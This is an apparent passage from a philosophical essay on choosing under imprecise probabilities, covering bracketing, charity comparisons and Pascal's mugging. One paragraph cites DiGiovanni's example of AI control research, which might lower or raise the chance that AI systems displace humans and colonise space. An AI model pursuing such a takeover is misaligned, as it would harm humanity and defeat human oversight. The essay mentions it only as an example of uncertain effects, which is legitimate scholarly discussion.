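
If she gives to AMF, the chance is q, which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected value is

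10 + q × (−100) + (1 − q) × 50 = 60 − 150q,

which is 15 when q is 0.3 and −60 when q is 0.8. AMF comes out ahead if q is below 0.36 and behind if q is above it. Both kinds of function are in the set, so neither gift is better and maximality allows both. Counting only the two children, AMF leads by M = 9. The effect on future generations, R, lies between −75 and 0, and the break-even value of −9 falls inside that range.

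Suppose that a sponsor adds a bonus worth 1 to the Make-A-Wish gift. It now scores 7 instead of 6, but AMF's range of −60 to 15 still includes values above and below that, so neither gift can be ranked as better. Make-A-Wish would need a bonus of 9 to be better, and AMF would need one of 66. If the two gifts had been exactly equal, any bonus to one of them, however small, would have made it better.

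Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it shows that "neither is better" doesn't mean "they are equal". If AMF were equal to both the ordinary wish and the wish with a bonus, the two wishes would be equal to each other, and they clearly aren't. It also explains why weak evidence for one charity may not help the donor choose, although it would if the two were tied.

### Why not settle on one probability?

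The simplest argument for a range is that any single figure would be arbitrary. AMF scores 7.5 and wins if the donor sets q at 0.35, but scores 4.5 and loses if she sets it at 0.37, and she knows nothing about population growth that favors either value. Kollin and colleagues trace this objection back at least to the logician George Boole, who in 1854 called it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation corresponds to any number.

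A related argument uses the philosopher James Joyce's proposal that a probability function belongs in the set if it is compatible with what the person knows. When she knows little, many functions qualify. Kollin and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what "compatible" means, but they think many functions clearly qualify for the catch-all, because there is no principled way to choose its initial probability. That claim is too sweeping for a chemical plant with a log of 100 incidents, where the Good-Turing method gives a reasonable estimate. It is much more convincing for a donation's effects over the next thousand years, for which no such record exists.

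The donor could get a single figure again by weighting the functions in the set. Equal weights on every value from 0.3 to 0.8 average out at q = 0.55, which gives AMF −22.5. Putting nine-tenths of the weight on 0.3 and the rest on 0.8 gives q = 0.35, and AMF comes out ahead again. The answer therefore depends on the weights, and the donor has no better grounds for choosing them than she had for choosing q. Kollin and colleagues think that demanding exact weights after admitting that exact probabilities are arbitrary "borders on incoherence".

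Critics answer that a donor who gives to AMF is already relying on a best guess, because she behaves as if q were below 0.36. Kollin and colleagues, drawing on work by Anna Mahtani, reply that the same donor would choose differently in slightly different circumstances, so her behaviour doesn't reveal a single probability. This is a good reply to the claim that she already has a precise belief, but it doesn't show that she would be wrong to follow Soares's recommendation and adopt one.

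Another objection is that using ranges can lead people into a sure loss. Suppose the donor has pledged her money to the Make-A-Wish appeal, which is worth 7 with the bonus. Under maximality, she may switch to AMF, and later from AMF to the ordinary appeal, which is worth 6. These two permitted switches leave her worse off by 1 under every function.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that she compare whole plans, and Kollin and colleagues adopt his answer. Switching twice is worse than not switching, so she rules that plan out before she starts. She can still switch to AMF and stay there. This prevents the loss without requiring her to pick a worse option. But when the second offer arrives, she has to remember what she gave up earlier, because her choice depends on more than the options she still has.

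A more serious complaint is that maximality allows too much. If the donor burns the money, neither child benefits and future generations get 5. That total falls within the range for bed nets, −60 to 15, so if those are her only two options, maximality allows her to burn the money. Adding Make-A-Wish as an option rules out burning, since donating there is worth 6 under every function and burning is worth 5, but only because the example assumes that wishes have no uncertain effects on the future.

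Kollin and colleagues reply that a description of someone's beliefs can be accurate even if it leads to unwelcome advice. That seems right. A doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient shouldn't claim to know just because she has to prescribe something. But keeping the value as a range leaves the donor without advice. A stricter rule could still provide some. Under a worst-case rule, for example, the donor would compare −60 with 6 and choose Make-A-Wish.

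### When the possibilities are vague

The donor knows what might happen and is unsure only about the odds. In the third of his essays on unawareness, DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the method to outcomes that people have described only vaguely or haven't thought of. It has four steps:

1. List the possibilities one has thought of, and add a catch-all.
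2. Split each into more specific versions.
3. Give each version a value, and use a set of probability functions to represent how likely the versions are.
4. Work out each option's expected value under every function.

For example, the conservationist could split "effects on other wildlife" into the gain of 30 and the loss of 30 that she considered earlier. One function gives the gain a weight of 0.8 and the loss 0.2, so the line is worth 18. Another reverses the weights, so the line is worth −18. With M = 10, the moth's advantage lies between −8 and 28, so neither option is better.

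More splitting has limited benefit, because even after a person has made as many distinctions as she can, each line still covers both good and bad futures and so needs its own catch-all. DiGiovanni admits that the values and weights in this model are arbitrary too, and defends it only as the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind. These arbitrary choices can change the conclusion, as in the donation case, where raising the bottom of the range for q from 0.3 to 0.36 would make Make-A-Wish the better option.

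The main disagreement is still about how wide the ranges should be. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of imprecision would defeat the case for longtermism, the view that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future. For instance, they didn't think any reasonable credal set contained a function under which efforts to reduce the risk from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this understates how often such efforts could backfire. He separates two things that an altruist needs to know:

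- whether the outcome she is aiming for would make the world better;
- whether her project would bring that outcome closer, without side effects that matter more.

His worked example is research on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if their aims conflict with ours. Such research might make it less likely that AI systems take over, or it might make the companies that build them complacent. He estimates that it changes the probability that AI systems displace humans and then colonise space by between −0.02 and 0.01. He is also unsure how bad that outcome would be compared with the same expansion under human control.

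He says he pulled these numbers "out of thin air" to make the point that nobody can do better. But if the range of effects includes both positive and negative values, the total usually will too, so the calculation can't show that the range should be that wide. Kollin and colleagues' examples have the same limitation. They note that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research on new pathogens could help someone build a biological weapon. These possibilities are reasons to widen a range, but how much depends on how likely they are. Greaves and MacAskill could accept them all and still think the range stays above zero.

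### Two ways to set effects aside

Many people would say the donor should give to AMF, because she knows what bed nets do for a child and has no idea what they do for future generations. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call bracketing. They divide an outcome's total value among its beneficiaries, so that the donor can set some beneficiaries aside and compare the options by their value to the rest. Bracketing has two versions.

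In bottom-up bracketing, a decision-maker considers each beneficiary separately and sets aside those for whom the comparison between the options is indeterminate. She then adds up the value for the rest and chooses the option that is better for them.

In top-down bracketing, she looks for groups whose combined total gives a determinate comparison, and keeps only those that aren't part of a larger group that also gives one. She chooses an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. If an option is better for some of the groups and worse for others, she gets no verdict.

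Kollin and colleagues report that bottom-up and top-down bracketing both set future generations aside and favour AMF by 10 to 1, but their figures don't support this. Future generations score 5 if the donor gives to Make-A-Wish. If she gives to AMF, they score 50 − 150q, which is 5 when q is 0.3 and lower for every other value in the range. By the paper's definition, Make-A-Wish is therefore better for them, so the donor can't set them aside. Bottom-up bracketing keeps all three beneficiaries, so the total is still indeterminate. Top-down bracketing also fails, because AMF is better for the two children together, while Make-A-Wish is better for the child with a wish and future generations together.

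Letting q be as low as 0.2 easily fixes this. Saving lives might then also make resources less likely to run out, so the effect on future generations could go either way.

| Group | AMF | Make-A-Wish | Better gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | AMF |
| Child with a wish | 0 | 1 | Make-A-Wish |
| Future generations | −70 to 20 | 5 | neither |
| Both children | 10 | 1 | AMF |
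| Child at risk and future generations | −60 to 30 | 5 | neither |
| Child with a wish and future generations | −70 to 20 | 6 | neither |
| All three | −60 to 30 | 6 | neither |

Now bottom-up bracketing keeps the two children and favours AMF. Top-down bracketing also favours AMF, because the two children are the largest group with a determinate comparison.

Bracketing sets aside an effect only when its direction is unknown. If a gift is no better for future generations under every function, and worse under some, those generations stay in the calculation even if nobody can say how much worse it is for them.

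Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing tends to favour helping people now over trying to improve the far future, because we usually know less about distant effects. This would give the donor a reason to buy bed nets that doesn't depend on the unknown effects cancelling out.

### An option that is worse whatever happens

Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option with a lower total in every possible state of the world. The figures in this example come from the paper, and the story is only for illustration. Ann, Ben and Cat live in different villages. A new road will reach either Ben's village or Cat's, and the credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 for Ben's. Option A gives 1 to Ann and 10 to whichever of Ben and Cat gets the road. Option B gives 20 to the one who doesn't get it.

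| Option | Road reaches Ben (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Total | Road reaches Cat (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that the road reaches Ben. He can expect 10p from option A and 20(1 − p) from option B, so A is better for him only if p is above 2/3. A is better for Cat only if p is below 1/3. Both comparisons are indeterminate, so bottom-up bracketing sets Ben and Cat aside. That leaves only Ann, who gets 1 from A and nothing from B. A is therefore better under this rule, although B's total is higher by 9 wherever the road goes.

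The loss has no upper limit. If all of Ben's and Cat's figures were 100 times larger, the rule would still choose A because it gives Ann one more point, and the total would be 1,001 instead of 2,000. But the example requires a wide credal set, one that extends below 1/3 and above 2/3. If p is known to be near a half, B is better for both Ben and Cat, and the problem disappears.

Top-down bracketing chooses B, because B is better for the three people as a group and no larger group exists. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because it never contradicts a comparison on which all the functions agree.

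They also consider the simpler repair of using bottom-up bracketing only when the overall total is indeterminate. Suppose we add a fourth person, Dan, whose prospects are uncertain enough to make the total indeterminate. Under the simpler rule, we would again choose A because of Ann. But B is still better for Ann, Ben and Cat together, and top-down bracketing can take that into account.

Top-down bracketing can also give odd results, favoring one option for each of two groups but the other option for the groups combined. Suppose Ann has a sister, Amy, who also gets 1 from option A and nothing from B. An official responsible only for Ann and Ben would set Ben aside and choose A. Another, responsible only for Cat and Amy, would set Cat aside and also choose A. But an official responsible for all four would choose B, which has a total of 20 compared with A's 12.

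Kollin and colleagues accept this result, because Ben and Cat together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone. Similarly, an insurer can know roughly how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. The oddity matters in practice, though, because charities and government departments usually look after only some of the people a decision affects.

### Rankings that go in a circle

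Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a cycle. The next example also uses the paper's figures, and the probability that the road reaches Ben's village can again be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Ann | Ben, if the road reaches him | Ben, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between X and Y, the comparison for Ben is indeterminate, and so is the total. Ann's interests then settle the comparison in favor of X. The same happens between Y and Z, where Ann's interests favor Y. But Z is always better than X for Ben, by 8 to 10 points, which outweighs the 2 points Ann loses. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, because Ben's interests are set aside in the first two comparisons and counted in the third.

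Some philosophers, including John Broome, think the meaning of "better than" rules out a cycle like this. Kollin and colleagues avoid the problem by treating bracketing as a theory of what to choose, not of what is better.

It is also unclear what to choose when all three options are available, since each loses to another. The paper uses a rule that excludes an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. None of the three has such a rival, so the rule allows any of them. If a slightly worse copy of X were added, the rule would exclude the copy, because X beats it and everything it beats.

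The hardest objection to answer concerns sequences of trades. Suppose an agent starts with X and is offered the chance to swap it first for X⁻, then for Y, then for Z, where X⁻ is a version of X that is 0.1 worse for both Ann and Ben. The offers end as soon as the agent accepts one.

She could plan backwards from the last offer, where she would swap X for Z. At the second offer, she would be choosing between Y now and Z later, and she would take Y. At the first, she would be choosing between X⁻ now and Y later, and she would take X⁻ because it gives Ann 1.9 instead of 1. She would end up with X⁻, although she could have kept X by refusing every offer.

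Kollin and colleagues respond by adding a filter before bracketing. The decision-maker first drops every plan that is worse than another workable plan according to all the functions in her credal set. Z is better than both X and X⁻ under every function, so she drops the plans that end with either of them. Bracketing then selects Y over Z, so she refuses the first offer and accepts the second.

This prevents the certain loss, but only because of the filter. Choosing between the remaining plans by coin toss would be just as safe. Bracketing also loses some of its authority, because she refuses X⁻ and ends up with Y even though bracketing ranks X⁻ above Y in a direct comparison. The authors accept this because they think agreement among all the functions should take priority.

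They are less confident about cases where a person could learn something between choices. A donor might be able to pay for research that would tell her how bed nets affect future generations, and so bring those generations back into the comparison. The paper's rule may not recommend the research even when it seems clearly worthwhile.

### People, moments or places

The result of bracketing depends on what counts as a beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues mention people, short episodes in people's lives, and regions of space and time, but they don't settle on one. DiGiovanni had earlier raised a worry about this kind of choice. If a donor says that she knows AMF saves lives and is clueless about the rest, that description favours AMF. But she can also say that her gift makes one particular future, with a huge number of happy people, less likely, and that she is clueless about the rest, which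 counts against AMF.

The most developed reply is *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an essay that a pseudonymous forum user entered in the competition about DiGiovanni's argument. It proposes that the beneficiaries should be individual people, because they are what altruists care about. One looks at everything an option might do to a person, now and later, and asks whether it is better for that person overall. This fixes the groups before anyone knows which option they will favour, so nobody can choose them to get a particular answer. The huge happy future counts only if it makes one of the options determinately better for particular people.

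In the discussion under the essay, tobycrisford tests this with an example. An action gets you a snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and has large effects on the far future whose direction nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the snack is worth 1 to you, the injury is worth −20, and the unknown effects could change the injured person's life by anything from −50 to 50. The result then depends on how one groups the effects.

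| Grouped by | Snack | Injury | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 for you | −70 to 30 for the injured person, so set aside | take the snack |
| Moment | 1 now | −20 when the injury happens | don't take it |

tobycrisford finds the first result wrong, and it is hard to disagree. Impartial Partially replies that if we are confident that a cut tomorrow would make someone's life worse, we should be about as confident about a cut in a hundred years. If we really aren't, the injured person has no reason to prefer either option. The reply adds that we also have reasons not to injure people that don't depend on adding up consequences.

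Jim Buhler points out that the same doubt applies to the snack, since you don't know that eating it will improve your life overall. If you can't predict that, the rule sets you aside as well and gives no guidance. Grouping by person therefore helps only if we can predict the net effect on at least one whole life. We can plausibly do that for a child whom a bed net saves from malaria, but much less so for someone who receives a small benefit.

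A larger difficulty is that most of our actions affect who is born. Many future people will exist only if the donor gives to AMF, and many others only if she gives to Make-A-Wish. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, argues that if living a happy life counts as better for a person than never existing, each gift is better for an enormous number of people. All of these people stay in the calculation, and the total effect on them is again indeterminate.

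Grouping by place could avoid this. A region of the Earth in a thousand years may contain a happy person whichever gift the donor makes, so the comparison for that region is indeterminate and she can set it aside. But Clifton concedes that places "don't seem morally relevant".

Impartial Partially rejects the idea that people who never exist have a welfare level of zero, but accepts that the prospect of a terrible life is a reason not to create it. Suppose one option saves Mel from malaria, which is worth 5 to her, but might also lead to the birth of Alice, whose suffering would count as −10. If the probability of Alice's birth could be anything from 0 to 1, the total lies between −5 and 5, and either choice is permissible. If Alice's life might instead be happy, the comparison for her is indeterminate, so the rule sets her aside and requires us to save Mel. Knowing less about Alice therefore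 leads to a clearer instruction, which is strange in a theory of how to act under uncertainty but follows directly from setting aside what we can't compare.

Clifton and DiGiovanni both raised the problem of people who may never exist. Impartial Partially responded by narrowing the essay's claim: the theory gives a verdict where altruists plausibly have one to give, and where it gives none, that is the right result. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, expects that the person-based version will rarely give guidance unless it can match people who exist under one option with similar people who exist under the other. On that evidence, the essay answers the charge that the grouping is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the theory would help a real donor.

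The essay also defends choosing A in the road example. Ann would beg us to choose A. Ben and Cat have no reason to object to either option, because neither is determinately better for them. If reasons to help come from individual people, our only reason comes from Ann.

To support this, Impartial Partially uses a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at every level, so someone who looks only at the list of levels will see no change, although every person is better off.

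Kagan's case shows that it can matter who gets what, but not that we may ignore Ben and Cat. Nobody loses in his example, whereas choosing A over B is certain to leave either Ben or Cat 20 points worse off. Once the road is built, that person will have a much stronger complaint than Ann would have had. Ben and Cat lack a complaint now only because we don't know which of them will lose. Clifton nevertheless called the case for the bottom-up version "very well-argued and compelling", although his own paper had rejected it.

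The essay's criticisms of the top-down version are harder to dismiss. If the largest groups disagree, a group of one person can block a verdict that favours a group of nearly everyone. Impartial Partially asks why a group's size shouldn't count and why the groups must be unanimous. Kollin and colleagues allow that there may be other reasonable ways to combine the groups but don't develop any.

### Is it a disguised zero?

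In the corrected donation case, a donor who uses bracketing compares 10 with 1, just as she would if she set R to zero. One could therefore raise the same objection to her that the Ninth Circuit raised to NHTSA, when the court said it failed to see the difference between no value and a value of zero.

The two methods give different answers in other cases. Suppose every function in her credal set puts R somewhere between −75 and −20. Setting R to zero would still favour AMF by 9. Bracketing favours Make-A-Wish, because the effect on future generations now has a known direction and outweighs the benefit to the child. The cycle is another sign that bracketing isn't just a way of setting unknown terms to zero. If Ben's welfare had a fixed value under each of X, Y and Z, the three totals would be ordinary numbers, which can't be ranked in a cycle.

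Still, whenever bracketing sets an effect aside, that comparison comes out as it would if the effect were zero. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to this step. When the reasons on both sides balance exactly, a small extra reason decides the matter. But when the comparison is indeterminate, the reasons don't balance, and a small extra reason needn't decide it: "For there was no tie to be broken." In the donor's case, a bonus point for Make-A-Wish didn't make it better than AMF, so it isn't obvious why AMF's lead of 9 among the two children should make AMF the right choice.

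Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a particular account of how reasons combine. On their bottom-up version, a beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate provides no reason. They admit that this still needs a justification, and their main one is that bracketing gives sensible answers in cases like the donor's. That is a weak defence against someone who doesn't share the intuition about AMF. Impartial Partially offers a better justification, which is that a person gives us a reason to choose an option only if it is better for her overall. But that argument supports the version that can choose an option with a lower total in every state.

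DiGiovanni, whom Impartial Partially quotes, doubts that a verdict from bracketing is as urgent as it would be if the other effects had cancelled out. He still cares about those effects, and he thinks they give him reasons on both sides that he can't weigh. Impartial Partially compares this with ordinary risk. Suppose saving a life also has an even chance of causing an enormous benefit or an enormous harm. We don't think this makes saving the life any less urgent, even though the harm may actually happen.

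The two cases differ when the choice is repeated many times. If the chances really are even and each rescue is independent, the enormous effects average out over many rescues, and the lives saved remain. A donor who uses bracketing can't count on this. If q is really 0.8, each gift to AMF does 66 points less good on average than a gift to Make-A-Wish, and a hundred donors who reason this way will together do 6,600 points less.

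## Tiny probabilities of enormous value: Pascal's mugging

Even an extremely unlikely outcome can decide the choice if its value is large enough, yet analysts often leave outcomes out of a calculation because they seem too unlikely to matter. Philosophers study this problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

### Two versions of the case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, introduced the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars. He says that our world is a computer simulation and that, if he doesn't get the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

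Yudkowsky chose such a number because of a common way of making Occam's razor exact. It gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the probability. The stranger's story needs a long program, because it includes another universe and a being who controls ours. But a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so putting that number in the story adds only a few bits to the program's length, and the number of victims grows far more than the probability shrinks.

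Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day, then raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000.

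The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake seems to be naming a probability before he hears the promise. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) replies that the chance of being paid falls as the promised sum rises, and points out that the mugger doesn't object when Pascal says this about money.

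Whether this reply works depends on how fast the probability falls as the promised benefit grows. Let p(N) be the probability that paying brings a benefit of N, so the expected benefit is N × p(N). If this product has an upper limit, a mugger can't extract more than that limit by promising more. Pascal's mugging arises when the promised benefit can grow faster than its probability falls, so that the product has no limit and, for any amount the mugger demands, some promise is large enough to justify paying it.

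Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who says that the probability of receiving N days is

p(N) = 1 / (10⁶ × (N + 1,000)).

The product N × p(N) is then always below one millionth, so no single promise is worth a wallet. The mugger responds by introducing his boss, who says that whenever he offers N days, 2ᴺ of his colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal can defeat this by choosing a function that falls much faster, but he admits that his only reason for choosing it is to avoid paying.

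### What happens when someone names the possibility

Before the stranger speaks, the possibility that five dollars could determine the fate of a vast number of people is part of R, along with countless others that nobody has listed. Once he speaks, that possibility has a description and a value. Anyone who gives it a probability above zero has to add it to M, where it can outweigh everything else.

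Suppose paying costs 5, and the outcome the stranger describes is worth 10²⁰ in the same units.

| Probability that paying brings it about | What the new line adds | Net value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, or zero | 0 | −5 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | −4 |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 10 | 5 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10,000 | 9,995 |

The break-even probability is 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A careful person who calls the stranger's story "almost certainly false" could still put its probability above or below that figure. Break-even analysis worked for the turbine rule because people had some idea of the harm a ton of NOx does. Here, nobody can estimate the probability well enough to compare it with the threshold.

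The mugger can also argue that nobody is entitled to assign a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰, because the chance of a mistake can be far larger than the probability a calculation produces, as Ord and colleagues argued about particle colliders. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, replies that this can't be a reason to raise the probability of every strange claim, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. For example, the mugger could say that our universe has a 30-digit serial number and recite it. There are 10³⁰ such numbers and at most one can be right, so on average each has a probability of no more than 10⁻³⁰. Some claims must therefore have probabilities this low, but it doesn't follow that the mugger's simpler claim is one of them.

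### Does an opposite possibility cancel it?

Perhaps refusing to pay is just as likely to bring about the same enormous benefit. Let p be the probability that paying brings it about and q the probability that refusing does. The expected gain from paying is

(p − q) × 10²⁰ − 5.

Paying is better if p exceeds q by more than 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If q exceeds p by more than that, the remote possibilities count against paying by more than five units. We can ignore these possibilities only if p and q differ by no more than 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If both are about 10⁻¹⁶, they have to agree to within 0.05 per cent. If the stranger raises the stakes to 10³⁰ and the probabilities stay the same, they have to agree to within 5 parts in 100 trillion.

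It is implausible that p and q are exactly equal, because the stranger has told us something about one possibility and nothing about the other. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2007 post says that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that makes p 1 per cent higher than q, the advantage of paying is 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁰ = 100, and she should pay.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the attempted mugging is instead evidence against the stranger having unlimited powers, since a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet. This is convincing, but it doesn't make the possibilities cancel out. If p is 1 per cent lower than q, she has a reason worth 100 to keep the wallet even if it is empty, so she reaches the sensible answer only because of her beliefs about magic.

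The idea of cancelling comes from the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, because the possible reward is infinite and what the believer gives up is finite. Critics reply that there are many possible gods, and some would reward other beliefs. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven.

The objection is stronger against the wager than against the mugging. An infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so if one possible god rewards belief and another rewards disbelief, both choices have infinite expected value, even if one god is a million times more likely than the other. The mugging's rewards are finite, so a small difference in probability still makes the expected values differ.

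Hiller and Hasan nevertheless defend a "many muggers" version of the objection. If Pascal refuses to pay, someone else in the alley might reward him for refusing with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. They say the mugger's trick is to draw attention to the remote rewards for paying while nobody thinks about the remote rewards for refusing. Pascal may ignore a newly named possibility if he realises he had overlooked an equal and opposite one. But he may not ignore the small chance that an unnecessary car journey will worsen climate change, because staying at home carries no matching risk.

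This explains well why the mugging feels like a trick. But it relies on evidential symmetry, and the stranger's words are evidence even if we can't tell which possibility they support. Hiller and Hasan concede that one possibility may in some objective sense be more likely, but say Pascal has no reason to expect more from either. DiGiovanni's objection to Symmetry, that having no reason to favour either possibility doesn't make the two exactly equal, applies here too.

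A credal set gives the same freedom to refuse without requiring an exact match. Suppose p − q could be anything from −10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁸. The remote possibilities then contribute between −100 and 100, so neither option is better and maximality lets her keep her money. A larger promise only widens that range, so no promise can oblige her to pay. However, the same kind of range could make almost any comparison indeterminate, because one can invent stories in which buying a loaf of bread saves a universe. She would then need something like bracketing to make ordinary choices.

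### A penalty for the number of people affected

One could also lower the probability directly. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate, but he doubts that such hypotheses are less likely to be true. The penalty would favour the idea that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing to simulate.

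The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty with a better rationale. Yudkowsky's 2013 post calls it the leverage penalty. Among N people, only a few can decide the fate of all the others, so a person picked at random has roughly a 1/N chance of being one of them. If the stranger offers to save N lives, paying saves about N × 1/N = 1 life on average, however large N is.

Saving one expected life for five dollars is still an excellent bargain, and she can improve it by haggling. If the stranger agrees to save N/500 lives for a penny, the smaller penalty raises the probability to 500/N, so she saves one expected life for a penny. Yudkowsky therefore adds the penalty for complexity. If the stranger's story takes 20 extra bits to describe, its probability falls by a further factor of about a million, so five dollars saves only about a millionth of a life in expectation.

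The most serious objection is that evidence can hardly ever overcome the penalty. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Bringing that hypothesis up to even odds would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and nobody could receive that much in a lifetime. Even if the stranger tore open the sky and rearranged the planets, the person he is asking would still have to be certain that he couldn't save those lives. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle.

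The penalty could also block ordinary science. He imagines a physicist whose simple equations fit every observation of dark energy but also imply that our descendants could number a googolplex. People alive today might prevent those descendants from existing, so the equations would mean that we have enormous leverage. A colleague who applied the penalty would therefore have to reject the equations.

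A person who uses the penalty can at least act sensibly. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, seeing it raises the probability of the stranger's claim from 1/N to 10⁹/N. Paying then saves a billion lives on average, so she hands over the money. Because N cancels out, her decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise. Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone who pays while remaining virtually certain that it won't help. He says that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake. He knew of no better solution than combining the two penalties, but he later called the problem "wide-open".

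The penalty causes much less trouble at the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that its future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far share responsibility for it. Under the penalty, this hypothesis starts with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, and he argues that looking around a room on Earth provides far more. So someone who applies the penalty can still believe that people today could affect an enormous future.

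The narrow bell curve in *A case for ignoring unawareness* also makes large claims less credible. With a standard deviation of 10, it shrinks a claim of 10²⁰ with a standard error of 10²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸. A bigger promise is worth less, so the mugger can't gain by raising it. But a critic can say, as Hiller and Hasan's mugger says to Pascal, that someone chose the curve to get the right answer.

### A limit on value

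If the value of outcomes has an upper limit, the mugger can't make his offer arbitrarily valuable. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, paying him 5 is justified only if the promised outcome is worth at least 5 × 10¹⁶. If the limit is below that figure, paying isn't justified, however many lives he names.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the trouble with a limit through a story about a dying person. God has given her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 0.999 probability of giving her ten years. He keeps making offers that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them she is almost certain to die that night.

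The table compares counting every year equally with an illustrative scale on which N years are worth 100N/(N + 100), so no life is worth more than 100.

| Swaps accepted | Years on the ticket | Probability | Expected years | Expected value with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 9.08 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 9,960 | 98.61 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 99,501 | 99.40 |
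| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 994,015 | 99.39 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | about 10⁴⁹'⁹⁷⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |

She accepts all 50,000 swaps if there is no limit. The limit makes her stop after five, which is much more sensible, but at the sixth she turns down 900,000 extra years to avoid a tenth of a percentage point of added risk. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes lets a tiny increase in risk outweigh any gain, however large.

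They think a limit is more plausible for one person's years of life than for other goods. A limit is especially hard to accept for harms. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill people, so protection against him requires a limit on how bad things can get. With such a limit, once enough people were suffering, adding another million would make things almost no worse.

A limit on total value can also make a choice depend on things the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a health service is deciding whether to take a small risk to save many more lives. If a vast number of people have already lived good lives in a distant galaxy, total value may be so close to its limit that the extra lives add almost nothing, whereas they would add a lot if the galaxy had always been empty. The health service would therefore need to know about the galaxy to choose, even though it can't affect anyone there.

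### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends small-probability discounting, an idea Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. One picks a threshold, treats any outcome less likely than that as having zero probability, and then maximises expected value as usual. If the threshold is one in a billion, Bostrom's mugger gets nothing, because Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is only one in 10 quadrillion.

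The most familiar objection is that the result depends on how one divides the risk. A 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe per century is about 1 in 3.65 million per day and 1 in 5.26 billion per minute. A government with a threshold of one in a million would take the risk seriously if it planned for the whole century. If it instead decided each morning whether to pay for that day's protection, it would never pay and would run the full 1 per cent risk.

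One can avoid this by applying the threshold to a whole plan instead of to each day. That helps with a single government, but a reduction in risk can also be divided among many people. A million donors might together reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, while each reduces it by only 1 in a billion. Whether a donor may ignore her own contribution then depends on whether she applies the threshold to it alone or to the donors' combined effect.

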